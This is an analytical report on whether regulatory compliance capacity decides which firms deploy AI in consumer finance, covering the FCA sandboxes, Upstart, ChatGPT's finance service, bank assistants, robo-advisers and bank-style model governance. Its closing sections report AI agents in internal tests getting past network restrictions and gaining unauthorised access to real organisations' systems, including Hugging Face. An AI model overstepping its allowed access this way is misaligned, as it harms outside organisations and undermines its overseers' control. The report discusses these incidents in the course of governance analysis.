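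Sample size probably matters too. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms in their fundraising comparison. They estimate that the chance of raising money fell by about 1 percentage point after entry, plus or minus about 7 points. That range includes the 3.1-point gain found in the other study but excludes a 50 percent increase, which would be nearly 10 points on a base of 19.6 percent. They also average over three years after entry, by which time the effect in the other study had faded.

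Most of this evidence is consistent with a modest, temporary gain for young firms. A better test would compare firms the FCA narrowly accepted with firms it narrowly rejected. The FCA doesn't publish the names of rejected firms, so it would have to run that comparison itself or give researchers access to its files.

Firms outside the sandbox may benefit more than the participants. Hellmann and colleagues found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more high-growth startups appeared in its industry in the second and third quarters afterwards, and more of them raised money after a year. They found no effect in some of the quarters they checked, and the FCA may have picked firms from industries that were about to grow.

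One plausible reason for it, though, is that once the FCA has accepted one firm's way of following a rule, others can copy it. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of crowdfunding sites, which got the FCA to agree that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. If the FCA accepted a startup's method for checking a chatbot's advice, other startups could use it, but so could large banks such as Barclays.

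### What funding and survival leave out

A startup can raise money for years without taking any customers from banks. Cornelli and colleagues had no systematic data on revenue or customers, and say it was too early to measure the effect on competition. Some participants they mention had many users. The budgeting app Money Dashboard had more than 500,000, but it read data from users' bank accounts rather than replacing them, and it closed in 2023 after another company had bought it. Another of their examples, the invoice insurer Nimba, partners with Barclays and Starling Bank, so its success means more business for those banks.

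Few of these firms sold anything like today's AI services. Distributed ledgers were the most popular technology in the first year, with 17 firms using them. Both studies cover only firms that entered by 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. In 2025, 31 percent of applications to the sandbox and its sister service involved AI, but it is too soon to know how those firms will do.

### Who takes part in the AI programmes

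The FCA now runs two programmes specifically for AI. In the Supercharged Sandbox, firms build and test early versions of a product on computers the FCA provides, using artificial data instead of real customers. Nvidia supplies computing technology for the programme, and the FCA announced in 2026 that Anthropic would give participants access to its Claude models. AI Live Testing is for firms that are almost ready to launch a product. They work with the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI systems, on how to evaluate the product and monitor it once customers use it.

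*AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026) explains that the FCA examines the whole system, including its controls and the people who oversee it, because a model's risks depend on how a firm uses it. Firms are testing uses across much of the range from information to payments. Those in the first cohort include debt resolution and financial advice (FCA, 2025), and those in the second include credit score insights and payments by AI agents (FCA, 2026).

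| Type of firm in AI Live Testing | First cohort, from October 2025 | Second cohort, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks, pension providers and wealth managers | NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows | Barclays, Scottish Widows, UBS |
| Other established financial firms | Monzo, Gain Credit, Homeprotect | Experian, GoCardless |
| Smaller technology firms | Snorkl | Aereve, Coadjute, Palindrome |

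Established firms hold 11 of the 15 places. Some of the labels are debatable. Monzo, for example, is a digital bank that was a startup ten years ago, but moving it to the bottom row would still leave established firms with 10 places. No company that develops a leading general-purpose AI model has a place of its own.

By contrast, the FCA took 22 of 132 applicants for the Supercharged Sandbox's first cohort and 21 of 199 for its second, according to its *Supercharged Sandbox* page. Only four of the 42 names listed across that page and the FCA's *AI Lab* page are established retail institutions: Principality, Shawbrook, Virgin Money and Scottish Widows. Most of the others are startups or software suppliers, including several that sell compliance tools to banks.

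So the programme where products reach customers consists mostly of incumbents, while newcomers mostly join the one for experimentation. The entry conditions largely explain this, since a firm can hardly test an AI system in live conditions without customers, and a bank has millions. Two large banks, HSBC and Lloyds, were already in the first cohort of the FCA's sandbox in 2016 (Ellis, *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*). The FCA also plans to encourage more incumbents to use its services, particularly in wholesale markets and general insurance.

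Live testing offers incumbents a different benefit, because they already have compliance staff but those staff are often unsure what the rules require of AI. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents describe pilots that work technically but never launch. Some blame the rules that make senior managers personally responsible, because it is unclear what counts as taking "reasonable steps" with AI. One firm said that people expect an AI system to be nearly perfect even when it already outperforms a person. A few months of work with the FCA could help a bank's managers overcome this caution. The delay that caution causes is the main weakness in the incumbents' case. The same paper reports that regulated firms hesitate to work with small AI suppliers because they doubt the suppliers' governance and resilience.

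No published results show whether any of this works. The FCA plans to release its evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027. It has published case studies of its other services, including one on Count Finance, which used the ordinary sandbox to test an app that gives fully automated financial advice. But the FCA chose the cases, and the studies don't include how often the advice was wrong.

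Hong Kong built its sandbox for generative AI around banks. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, chose 10 banks with 15 projects for the first cohort in 2024, and 20 banks with 27 projects for the second in 2025. Technology companies took part as the banks' partners, 4 in the first cohort and 14 in the second. The arrangement helps AI companies that want to sell to banks, but not those that want to compete with them.

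The United States adopted sandboxes late, which Hellmann and colleagues attribute to its uniquely complex system of regulators. Arizona opened the first state sandbox for fintechs in 2018, and Utah and Texas have since set up programmes for AI. A state can relax its own licensing rules, but it can't suspend federal laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act. The bill would let firms propose another way of meeting a federal regulator's rules while they test an AI product.

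### Upstart's no-action letter

The CFPB tried something similar with a single company, Upstart, giving it a first no-action letter in September 2017 and a second in November 2020, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Requested by Upstart, the CFPB Terminates its No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model used unconventional data, and the company could not be sure how fair lending law applied to the model.

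Under the second letter, the CFPB promised not to take action against Upstart for using the model, whether as discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or as an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022)). The promise did not bind state regulators or stop borrowers from suing. In return, Upstart had to tell the CFPB before making any significant change to the model. The first letter had already required regular reports on lending and compliance. In *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation announcing our first no-action letter*, the CFPB stressed that it was not endorsing any particular variable or technique.

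The reports produced some of the few public figures on how an AI credit model treats applicants. In August 2019 the CFPB published Upstart's comparison of its model with a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 percent lower (for example, about 21 percent instead of 25 percent). The fair lending tests found no disparities that called for further analysis.

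Upstart ran the comparison itself, and the traditional model may have been worse than the one a large bank would use. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax later reviewed Upstart's lending under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups, and found in 2022 that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. A regulator that relies on a company's own tests may therefore miss what an outsider would find.

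On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB needed time to review them, so Upstart asked it to terminate the no-action letter, and the agency did so that June. *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (Manas, 2022) reports that Upstart said it needed to keep its risk models accurate and also mentioned the CFPB's changing priorities.

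Upstart gave up the protection of its no-action letter because waiting for the regulator had become a bigger burden than the legal risk. It kept lending with its model, so by then it did not need the letter to stay in business. It is harder to say whether it needed one in 2017, when investors and partner banks knew much less about AI lending.

A firm testing a chatbot would face the same choice more often. If its supplier updates the model every twelve weeks, a six-month test will include two updates. Under Upstart's terms, the firm would have to report each significant update in advance and perhaps wait for a review, or finish the test on a model the supplier has already replaced.

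## Who actually offers AI services to consumers

Sandboxes show which firms want to try out a product, but the services already available to consumers are a more direct test of whether compliance capacity decides who deploys AI. If it does, banks should have launched the riskier services before other firms did, and their share of services should rise with risk, from information to advice, credit decisions and payments.

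The table lists well-known American examples rather than the whole market. Companies count users differently, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

| Type | Service | Kind of firm | Started | Published use | Who holds the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Erica | Bank | 2018 | Over 21 million active users | Bank of America |
| Information | ChatGPT, general money questions | AI company | 2022 | Over 200 million people a month | None needed |
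| Advice | Betterment | Fintech | 2010 | About 1 million customers | Betterment, as a registered adviser |
| Advice | Perplexity, with bank and loan accounts | AI company | April 2026 | None found | None needed to read accounts |
| Advice | ChatGPT Finances | AI company | May 2026 | None found for connected accounts | OpenAI is not a registered adviser |
| Advice | Visa's AI Financial Assistant | Card network, through banks | July 2026 | None found | The bank that issues the card |
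| Credit decision | Upstart | Fintech | 2014 | Over 100 partner lenders | Mostly partner banks and credit unions |
| Moving money | Digit | Fintech | 2015 | None found | Partner banks |
| Moving money | Fargo, transfers on request | Bank | 2023 | Over 1 billion interactions of all kinds | Wells Fargo |
| Moving money | Mercury Command | Fintech | June 2026 | None found | Partner banks |
| Moving money | ChatGPT Work, on some websites | AI company | August 2026 | None found | The customer's own bank |

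### ChatGPT's finance service

In April 2026 OpenAI hired the team behind Hiro Finance, an AI personal finance startup. Hiro's chief executive, Ethan Bloch, had founded Digit, the savings app that overdrew its customers. Quartz reports that OpenAI credited Hiro's expertise but did not give the team sole responsibility for the new service, and that work on the service began before the deal.

ChatGPT's personal finance service opened on May 15 as a preview for Americans who subscribed to ChatGPT Pro at $100 a month. A user picks a bank and logs in through Plaid, which connects to more than 12,000 institutions. Plaid then passes the user's balances, transactions, investments and debts to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot can't see full account numbers or change anything in an account, and it does not replace professional financial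 advice.

OpenAI opened the service to the cheaper Plus plan on June 25. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it added credit scores from Experian on September 21 and extended the service to the free version and the low-cost Go plan on October 2. The service went from a $100-a-month preview to a free product in 20 weeks. A bank that spent 12 of those weeks validating the model would have had eight left for the rest of the work.

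OpenAI also reported that more than 200 million people a month were asking ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and similar matters. That figure predates the new service and doesn't seem to be limited to the United States. It indicates the service's potential audience, not how many people have connected an account.

More than 50 finance professionals helped OpenAI evaluate the service. The default model scored 79 out of 100 on OpenAI's own benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks, and the model for Pro subscribers scored 82.5. Nobody seems to have published scores for a human adviser or a bank's assistant on the same tasks, so it's hard to say whether these scores are good.

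The announcement includes a sample savings plan for someone who earns $110,000 a year. The plan sets spending limits that it expects to save about $705 a month, but the spending figures in the same example don't support that total:

| Category | Average spending per month | Proposed limit | What the limit would save | What the plan counts as saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
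| Shopping | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transport | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $667 | $543 to $652 | $15 to $124 | $125 |

The averages are the example's spending between February 1 and May 9, divided by 14 weeks and converted to monthly amounts. With another $30 from cancelled subscriptions, the limits would save roughly $235 to $345 a month, or between a third and a half of the amount promised in the plan.

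The plan also recommends automatically moving $500 a month into savings. Unless this person already had money left over, their account would run short by at least $155 a month. Unlike Digit, ChatGPT can't make the transfer, so the user can check the sums first. The example is marketing material, and the person's spending might have risen recently. Even so, a reviewer could have found the problem in ten minutes by checking the sums with a calculator.

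According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the chatbot is not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser or broker-dealer, and its answers are only for information and planning. But OpenAI also suggests that users ask ChatGPT for a practical plan to pay down their credit card debt. Such a plan looks like the individual advice that makes a firm a covered person under federal consumer law, and a disclaimer doesn't obviously change that.

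OpenAI leaves the more heavily regulated steps to other companies. It wants users to get a card recommendation, see their chance of approval and apply inside ChatGPT, with Intuit providing the service. Plugins from other firms can support trades, and those firms handle the account connection, the confirmation and the trade. This lets OpenAI keep the conversation with the customer while a partner takes on most of the duties that come with the transaction.

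Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, offered something similar five weeks earlier. Its users could already connect investment accounts. On April 9 it added current accounts, savings and loans, also through Plaid, according to McGuirk's (2026) announcement, *Plaid and Perplexity expand integration to power personalized financial insights*. Subscribers to its Pro and Max plans can use the data to build a budget or a debt repayment plan.

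Both AI companies depend on Plaid, which depends on the banks. Robinson (2026), in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, adds that besides passing on data, Plaid has trained its own model to interpret the cryptic descriptions on bank statements. Plaid reports that the model classifies income 48 percent more accurately. Robinson is Plaid's chief technology officer, so this is the company's account of its own product. If it is right, some of the quality of ChatGPT's advice comes from a supplier that any bank or startup can also hire.

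Dylan Lerner, an analyst at Javelin Strategy, thinks ChatGPT could threaten banks even without handling payments. In American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, Lerner argues that it could become the place where people think about their money, which might reduce banks to infrastructure. A bank would still earn interest on a customer's deposits but would find it harder to sell that customer a loan.

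### What banks offer

Bank of America launched Erica eight years before ChatGPT's finance service. In 2025, 20.6 million people used Erica nearly 700 million times, or about 34 times each (Bank of America, 2026). By April 2026 it had more than 21 million active users (Donoghue, 2026, *AI gives Bank of America 'places to go we haven't gone'*). Bank of America has since reported nearly 200 million interactions a quarter, so use is still growing.

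Wells Fargo (2026) announced in March that its virtual assistant, Fargo, had passed a billion interactions in less than three years. EMARKETER's *Wells Fargo shows virtual assistants are table stakes for banks* describes customers asking Fargo in ordinary language to check a balance, find account information or transfer money. Capital One, Chase, U.S. Bank and Truist also have assistants.

Banks therefore offered AI assistants early, and those assistants are still in use. But an interaction can be as small as a balance check, and the assistants mostly help customers with their accounts at that bank. Someone with a Wells Fargo checking account, a Capital One card and a car loan from a credit union can get a plan covering all three more easily from ChatGPT than from Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo.

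Banks have been more careful with newer AI. In June 2026, Fifth Third, a regional bank in Cincinnati, added an AI navigation aid to its mobile app to help customers find what they need in fewer steps (Crosman, 2026, *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app*). Such a tool can send a customer to the wrong page, but it is unlikely to tell anyone to stop paying a loan.

Another cautious approach is to give the AI to employees. More than 18,000 Bank of America employees use a tool called EricaAssist while they serve customers. In July 2026, the bank added generative AI that suggests what to do in under three seconds (Bank of America, 2026). The bank reports that EricaAssist shortens the average call by nearly a minute. An employee can catch a wrong answer before the customer hears it, so the bank gets much of the saving with less risk. A count of consumer chatbots would not include this kind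 of deployment, although it affects millions of customers.

Banks can also buy an AI assistant from a supplier. In July, Visa introduced one that card issuers can build into their own apps. It draws on data from 257 billion transactions a year (Adams, 2026, *Visa debuts AI-based financial advice*). A small bank that already has a licence and customers could use Visa's technology to offer conversational advice without hiring many engineers.

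### Lending and moving money

AI lending services are hard to count because borrowers rarely see the AI that decides on their loans. When a credit union makes a loan with Upstart's model, the loan could count as a success for either the newcomer that built the model or the incumbent that holds the licence. Many banks also use machine learning in their own lending but seldom disclose which decisions it makes. No leading AI company seems to decide on consumer loans in its own name.

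Services that move money differ in who chooses the amount. When a customer tells Fargo to transfer $200 to savings, the customer has chosen the amount, the account and the time. Large banks have offered this kind of service for years. Letting software choose the amount, as Digit did from 2015, is much riskier. Digit offered this service first, despite having far less compliance capacity than a large bank.

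Mercury Command, launched in June 2026, also carries out customers' instructions while they watch, according to PYMNTS's *Mercury Deploys Conversational AI Interface Across FinTech Platform* (2026). Mercury mainly serves businesses and relies on partner banks, which NerdWallet lists as Evolve, Choice and Column. NerdWallet also notes that federal authorities took action against Evolve and Choice in 2023 and 2024. Mercury could launch its assistant without its own bank because it controls the platform where customers see their accounts.

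AI companies don't have that control. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's service for longer tasks, has been able to act on some websites after the user signs in (OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026)). OpenAI therefore already sells something close to the technology needed to pay a bill on a bank's website, but the largest banks don't allow outside agents.

### Which firms chatbots recommend

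As more people ask chatbots where to open an account, the answers could affect which firms grow. Crosman (2026), in *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks*, reported in September that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended Mercury far more often than licensed institutions in conversations about small-business banking. Recommendations based on compliance capacity should have favoured the licensed institutions, since Mercury depended on other firms' licences.

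But the study covered only small-business banking, where Mercury specialises and is well known among startups. A July study of consumer banking had found nearly the opposite. Crosman (2026) reports in *JPMorgan owns AI answers. Here's how rivals can compete* that JPMorgan had nearly a third of the models' "mindshare", based on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. JPMorgan holds a little over a tenth of American deposits, so it did much better in the chatbots' answers than in the market.

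The wording of the questions also matters. American Banker's *Do you know what Gen AI is saying about your bank?* describes an AIVO Journal study in which four chatbots gave different answers to basic questions about banks, and the answers changed as the testers added prompts. A convincing study would repeat many realistic questions on different days and publish all of them. It would also track what people did next, because a recommendation does little for Mercury if the customer stays with Chase.

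Together, the studies give little reason to think that chatbots favour fintechs in general. Chatbots seem to favour whichever firm is prominent in writing about a particular product, and a large bank or a fashionable startup can be prominent without good compliance.

### Automated investment advice

Consumer finance has already been through one contest of this kind, over automated investment advice. A robo-adviser asks customers about their age, goals and tolerance for losses, then buys a mix of low-cost funds and adjusts it as prices change. Betterment opened to the public in 2010, and Wealthfront began automated investing in 2011. Schwab and Vanguard, long-established investment firms, followed in 2015.

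| Service | Approximate assets | Usual yearly charge for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, including plans with human advisers | Over $300 billion (2024) | About 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Wealthfront | $88 billion (July 2025), more than half of it in cash accounts | 0.25% on investments |
| Schwab Intelligent Portfolios | $80 billion (2024) | None for the basic service |
| Betterment | $65 billion (2025) | 0.25% for most customers |

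Vanguard's total overstates the success of automation because much of it comes from customers who can talk to a human adviser. Still, both incumbents grew large despite launching about five years late. Several other established firms gave up. JPMorgan closed its automated service in 2024, and Goldman Sachs arranged to move its customers to Betterment that year. UBS agreed in 2022 to buy Wealthfront for $1.4 billion, but they called off the deal. Wealthfront went public in December 2025.

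Compliance capacity doesn't explain this pattern well. JPMorgan and Goldman had far larger compliance departments than Betterment, which ended up with Goldman's customers. The legal barrier was also fairly low. The SEC normally has to decide on an adviser's registration within 45 days, while getting a bank charter takes months or years.

Three incumbents also got into regulatory trouble despite their experience, but all of them stayed in business. Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that it had misled customers about the cash in their portfolios. Betterment paid $9 million in 2023 and Wealthfront $250,000 in 2018, both over statements about an automated service that sells losing investments to reduce tax.

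Price explains somewhat more. Schwab charged nothing for the basic advice because it earned interest on the part of each portfolio it kept in cash. That put pressure on startups charging 0.25 percent. But Vanguard's plan with human advisers cost 0.30 percent and still grew larger than any of them, so customers weren't simply choosing the lowest price.

Having existing customers seems to matter most. Suppose a startup spends $300 on advertising to win a customer who invests $10,000. At a fee of 0.25 percent a year, it earns $25 annually and needs 12 years to recover the $300. Vanguard could offer the same service at almost no cost to someone who already had $100,000 in its funds, and could earn $300 in the first year. The startups survived partly because their customers grew richer. Betterment now holds an average of about $65,000 per customer and earns roughly $160 a year from each. Wealthfront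 also attracted large cash deposits, which it places with partner banks.

JPMorgan had tens of millions of customers and still closed its service, so having customers is not enough. Most of them had come for a current account or a credit card, while Vanguard's had come to invest. An AI company may have the same difficulty, because most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users started using it for reasons unrelated to their finances. The 200 million who ask it financial questions are more promising, although they may not be willing to hand over $100,000.

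The precedent probably fits AI advice better than AI payments. Once a customer has moved their investments to a robo-adviser, it can hold or direct them without daily access to accounts at a rival bank. A bill-paying agent, however, needs the bank's cooperation for every payment.

### AI use by size and type of firm

Most surveys are too broad to show whether firms with more compliance staff put more AI in front of customers. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) covers pilots aimed mainly at the banks' own productivity. The CSBS survey found a similar share of community banks piloting AI or using it in limited ways. But AI agents are more advanced than AI tools in general, so the two figures don't show that small banks have caught up with large ones.

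Neither figure measures how many banks let customers use the AI. A bank that summarises meetings with AI and one that lets AI advise borrowers could both answer yes. A better survey would cover each of the four types of service separately, record whether customers deal with the AI directly, and include fintechs. It would also record the size of each firm's compliance staff, since total assets are a poor substitute.

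Survey results on consumer trust are changing in a way that may help newcomers. *How banks can stay ahead on financial advice in the AI era* (Ni, 2026) reports that consumers increasingly trust outside AI tools nearly as much as their own bank. In January, Oliver Wyman found that people trusted banks with their data more than they trusted AI developers with it. The two surveys may have asked different questions, and people can trust a chatbot's explanation of a mortgage without trusting the company behind it with their bank statements. But banks probably can't count on trust to bring customers back to their own assistants.

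### Does the incumbents' share rise with the duties?

Compliance capacity does decide which firms deploy AI if the measure is who holds the licence. General money questions, such as how compound interest works, don't need a bank to answer them, and AI companies probably answer far more of them than banks' assistants do. AI companies, fintechs and established investment firms all offer advice. In lending, Upstart has mostly relied on banks and credit unions to make the loans. Every service in the table that moves money does so from an account at a licensed bank.

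Where the law requires a bank, one will be involved even if it does little more than hold the money, so a bank's presence is weaker evidence than it seems that compliance capacity decides which firms deploy AI. The share of customer relationships that banks hold is a better test, and it doesn't rise steadily as regulatory duties get heavier. Upstart and Mercury deal with the customer in services that carry heavy duties, while Bank of America's assistant, Erica, answers simple questions for millions of customers.

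The order of launches also goes against the claim. Newcomers were the first to offer automated investment advice and software that chose how much to save. Banks were ahead with assistants that make simple transfers, which they could build on their existing payment systems. If large compliance departments helped firms launch the riskiest services, some large bank should by now offer an agent that freely decides which bills to pay. None seems to do so for ordinary consumers, although Bank of America plans to add AI agents to more of the services its customers use.

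The evidence on payments by outside agents doesn't distinguish the effect of compliance capacity from the effect of control over accounts. ChatGPT might stay out of payments because OpenAI doesn't want the legal duties, or because the banks would block it anyway. OpenAI chose read-only access in May, five months before the large banks announced their restrictions, which suggests that the restrictions were not the only reason.

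Britain licenses personal debt advice, and ChatGPT's finance service is available only in the United States. This is consistent with licensing keeping newcomers out, though American companies often launch at home first. British consumers still use general chatbots. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found in February that 49 percent of 1,029 members it surveyed used AI, and it cites Lloyds Bank research in which 37 percent of AI users used it for investment research and recommendations. The licence requirement may therefore be keeping out the version of ChatGPT that can see a person's debts, while people continue to consult the general version without that access.

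## What this means for safety standards

When supervised incumbents deploy AI first, whether consumers are safer depends on how careful the incumbents are and what people use in the meantime.

### Why a supervised firm might be safer

A bank's validators can miss a fault in a debt assistant or be overruled when they object to it, but at a startup whose engineers approve their own work, the fault may go unchallenged. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the challenge must come before the decision. If staff log an objection afterwards, the record shows that somebody heard it but not that it could have stopped the launch.

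They also want every important decision to have a named owner. Large British banks already do roughly this, with a senior manager personally accountable for model risk. A manager who must sign the approval has a good reason to read the test results first.

Banks also keep records that help them find and repay customers they have harmed, and they have capital and a charter to lose. Their capital matters more now that insurance is less certain. According to an opinion article in American Banker, insurers have had standard wording since January 1 that lets them exclude generative AI claims. A large bank can still pay customers from its own funds, but a startup that was counting on its insurer may not have the money.

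### When rules and caution don't protect customers

A bank can follow all its own rules and still treat customers badly. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI agents in regulated finance, takes its title from one way this can happen. Suppose a bank uses three agents: one chooses who sees a loan offer, one prequalifies people and one decides on applications. The bank requires that Black consumers get through each stage at a rate at least 85 percent of the white rate. At each stage the figure is 90 percent, so every agent passes. But across all three stages, Black consumers get loans at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of the white rate. The bank would notice this only if it tested the agents together.

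Caution also has a cost. Suppose a good answer about debt saves a person $100 a year on average. A firm can launch its assistant now, with harmful answers in 1 percent of cases, or spend another year on testing and get that down to 0.2 percent. If a harmful answer costs $1,000, the average gain from the quick version is:

0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $89 a year

| | Quick version | Careful version, a year later |
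|---|---|---|
| Average yearly gain if a harmful answer costs $1,000 | $89 | $98 |
| Average yearly gain if a harmful answer costs $20,000 | −$101 | $60 |

In the first row, waiting costs each person $89, and the extra $9 a year takes about ten years to recover that. In the second row, the quick version does more harm than good, perhaps because people stop paying a mortgage and lose the house, so waiting protects them. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a long review makes more sense for an assistant that discusses foreclosure than for one that explains late fees.

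A bank can also lower its assistant's error rate by having it refuse hard questions, for example by answering every question about bankruptcy with a phone number. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Consumer Reports' *Key Actions State Financial Regulators Can Take* (2025) cites the organisation's own research, in which people who used chatbots were three times more likely than those who spoke to a person to say they hadn't got the help they wanted. Nearly half had difficulty reaching a person. Many of them can now ask ChatGPT instead, which no financial examiner routinely checks.

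The case for supervised incumbents also depends on active supervision. In September the OCC's head, Jonathan Gould, said the agency was limiting how many days its examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop policies that make it harder to criticise banks, saying the policies could hinder oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). When examiners visit less often, a bank's managers will have less reason to listen to its validators, even though the bank won't dismiss them right away.

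### One wrong answer about an old debt

Suppose a collector is pursuing someone for a seven-year-old credit card debt of $3,000. In many states the collector can no longer win a lawsuit over a debt that old, but even a small payment may restart the time limit for suing. The person asks a chatbot what to do, and it suggests paying $50 as a sign of good faith. The collector could then win a lawsuit for the remaining $2,950.

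| | Bank's assistant | General AI company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who probably finds the error | Validators, complaints staff or an examiner | The user, perhaps only when the collector sues |
| Who has to correct it | The bank, which a supervisor can press to act | The company, though a regulator may never ask |
| What an American can recover | A goodwill payment, or damages under state law | Damages under state law, within the limits of the company's terms |
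| What a British consumer can recover | Compensation that the Financial Ombudsman Service orders | Nothing through the ombudsman, unless the company is authorised |

A validator might catch this before launch by asking the AI about old debts. Otherwise the bank will probably learn of it from a complaint. If 1,000 customers got the same answer and 20 complain, the bank can search its stored conversations for the other 980.

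An AI company has the skills to do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests after OpenAI disclosed a security incident in July. It eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. But those were test transcripts, and Anthropic had an alarming reason to look. One user's complaint about a $50 payment might not prompt a search, and other users may have deleted their conversations.

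Once the AI company knows about the error, though, it can correct the model for all its users, including any banks that license it. A bank can usually only add an instruction to its own assistant and tell the supplier.

American customers' prospects of compensation differ less between the bank and the AI company than one might expect. Regulation E doesn't help either firm's customers, because they authorised the $50 payment. Only regulators can enforce the FTC Act and the federal ban on abusive practices, so a customer who wants to sue has to rely mainly on state law. Some states' consumer statutes exempt banks, which could leave the bank's customer with a weaker claim. Both kinds of firm often require arbitration, and AI companies commonly warn that answers may be wrong and cap their liability. Few lawyers would take a $2,950 case. The bank's customer benefits mainly from a complaints department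 that can decide to pay, and from the supervisor it reports to. British customers of an authorised firm have a clearer advantage, because they can use the ombudsman for free.

### Bank model rules as a template for AI companies

Writers on AI governance have borrowed ideas from banks for years. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies a scheme in which the people running a product manage its risks, separate risk staff challenge them, and internal auditors check both. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for the auditors. In *Future of AI Governance*, Jordan (2025) sees banks' decades of model risk management as a blueprint, but concedes that AI governance has to cover more risks and more people. Jordan's firm, FairNow, sells AI governance software. GARP, an association of risk managers, argued in February 2026 that independent validation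 and effective challenge remain sound principles, but that firms now have to apply them to very different systems.

Critics doubt that the methods will still work after the change. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that bank model rules assume a validated model will keep producing stable results until the next review. Limits on a trading system's actions don't show whether the way it makes decisions has drifted since validation. The American Banker article describes a further problem with agents that pass work to one another, citing a test in which one compromised agent corrupted 87 percent of later decisions within four hours.

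Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, prefers to borrow from a different part of banking regulation. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have watched for risks that build up across many banks as well as inside each one. Mehta proposes similar rules for AI developers, under which faster growth in a model's capabilities would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Consumer finance has a similar problem, because if ten banks build debt assistants on the same model, all ten may give the same bad advice in the same week, even though each bank validated its own assistant.

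The critics are more convincing about how to test AI, but the supporters are more convincing about who should do the testing. An AI company can also copy some practices more fully than others.

### Independent validation

AI companies have started to let in outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

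AI companies can therefore do as banks do, separating the people who build models from the people who check them and giving the checkers access to inside information. They may improve on banks by publishing their validation reports, which banks normally keep confidential.

The proposed bank-style supervision of AI does not include the power to stop a launch. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, notes that bank examiners can order a bank to end an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, while the proposed AI evaluators can only investigate and report. If the company also chooses the evaluators and is free to ignore them, Hill thinks they look much like an internal compliance department. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto, but says they can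 make a company face a risk before it decides. Both comments come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a fund that all the AI companies contribute to. Evaluators would follow written steps for escalating a concern and, as the last step, could halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract could establish this before any law does. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house similarly examined its member banks and expelled those that failed the examination.

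Banking also shows how such arrangements fail. Switzerland's regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Examiners can also grow too close to the banks they oversee. According to *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026), the GAO has criticised the FDIC for not requiring case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Evaluators with desks at an AI company could grow too close to it in the same way. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, where they could face the same risk.

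Speed is harder to fix, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A review team that needs longer than the time between releases falls further behind with each release. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings "review debt" and want companies to publish how long they take to build each model and how long outsiders take to check it.

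Evaluators of advanced models mostly look for dangers such as help with weapons or loss of human control. A model could pass those tests and still give wrong answers about old debts. An AI company that offers debt advice would also need reviewers who know debt law, and a bank can more easily find such people among its own staff.

### Incident records

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. An incident log like those banks keep, with someone responsible for following up each entry, might have shortened that delay.

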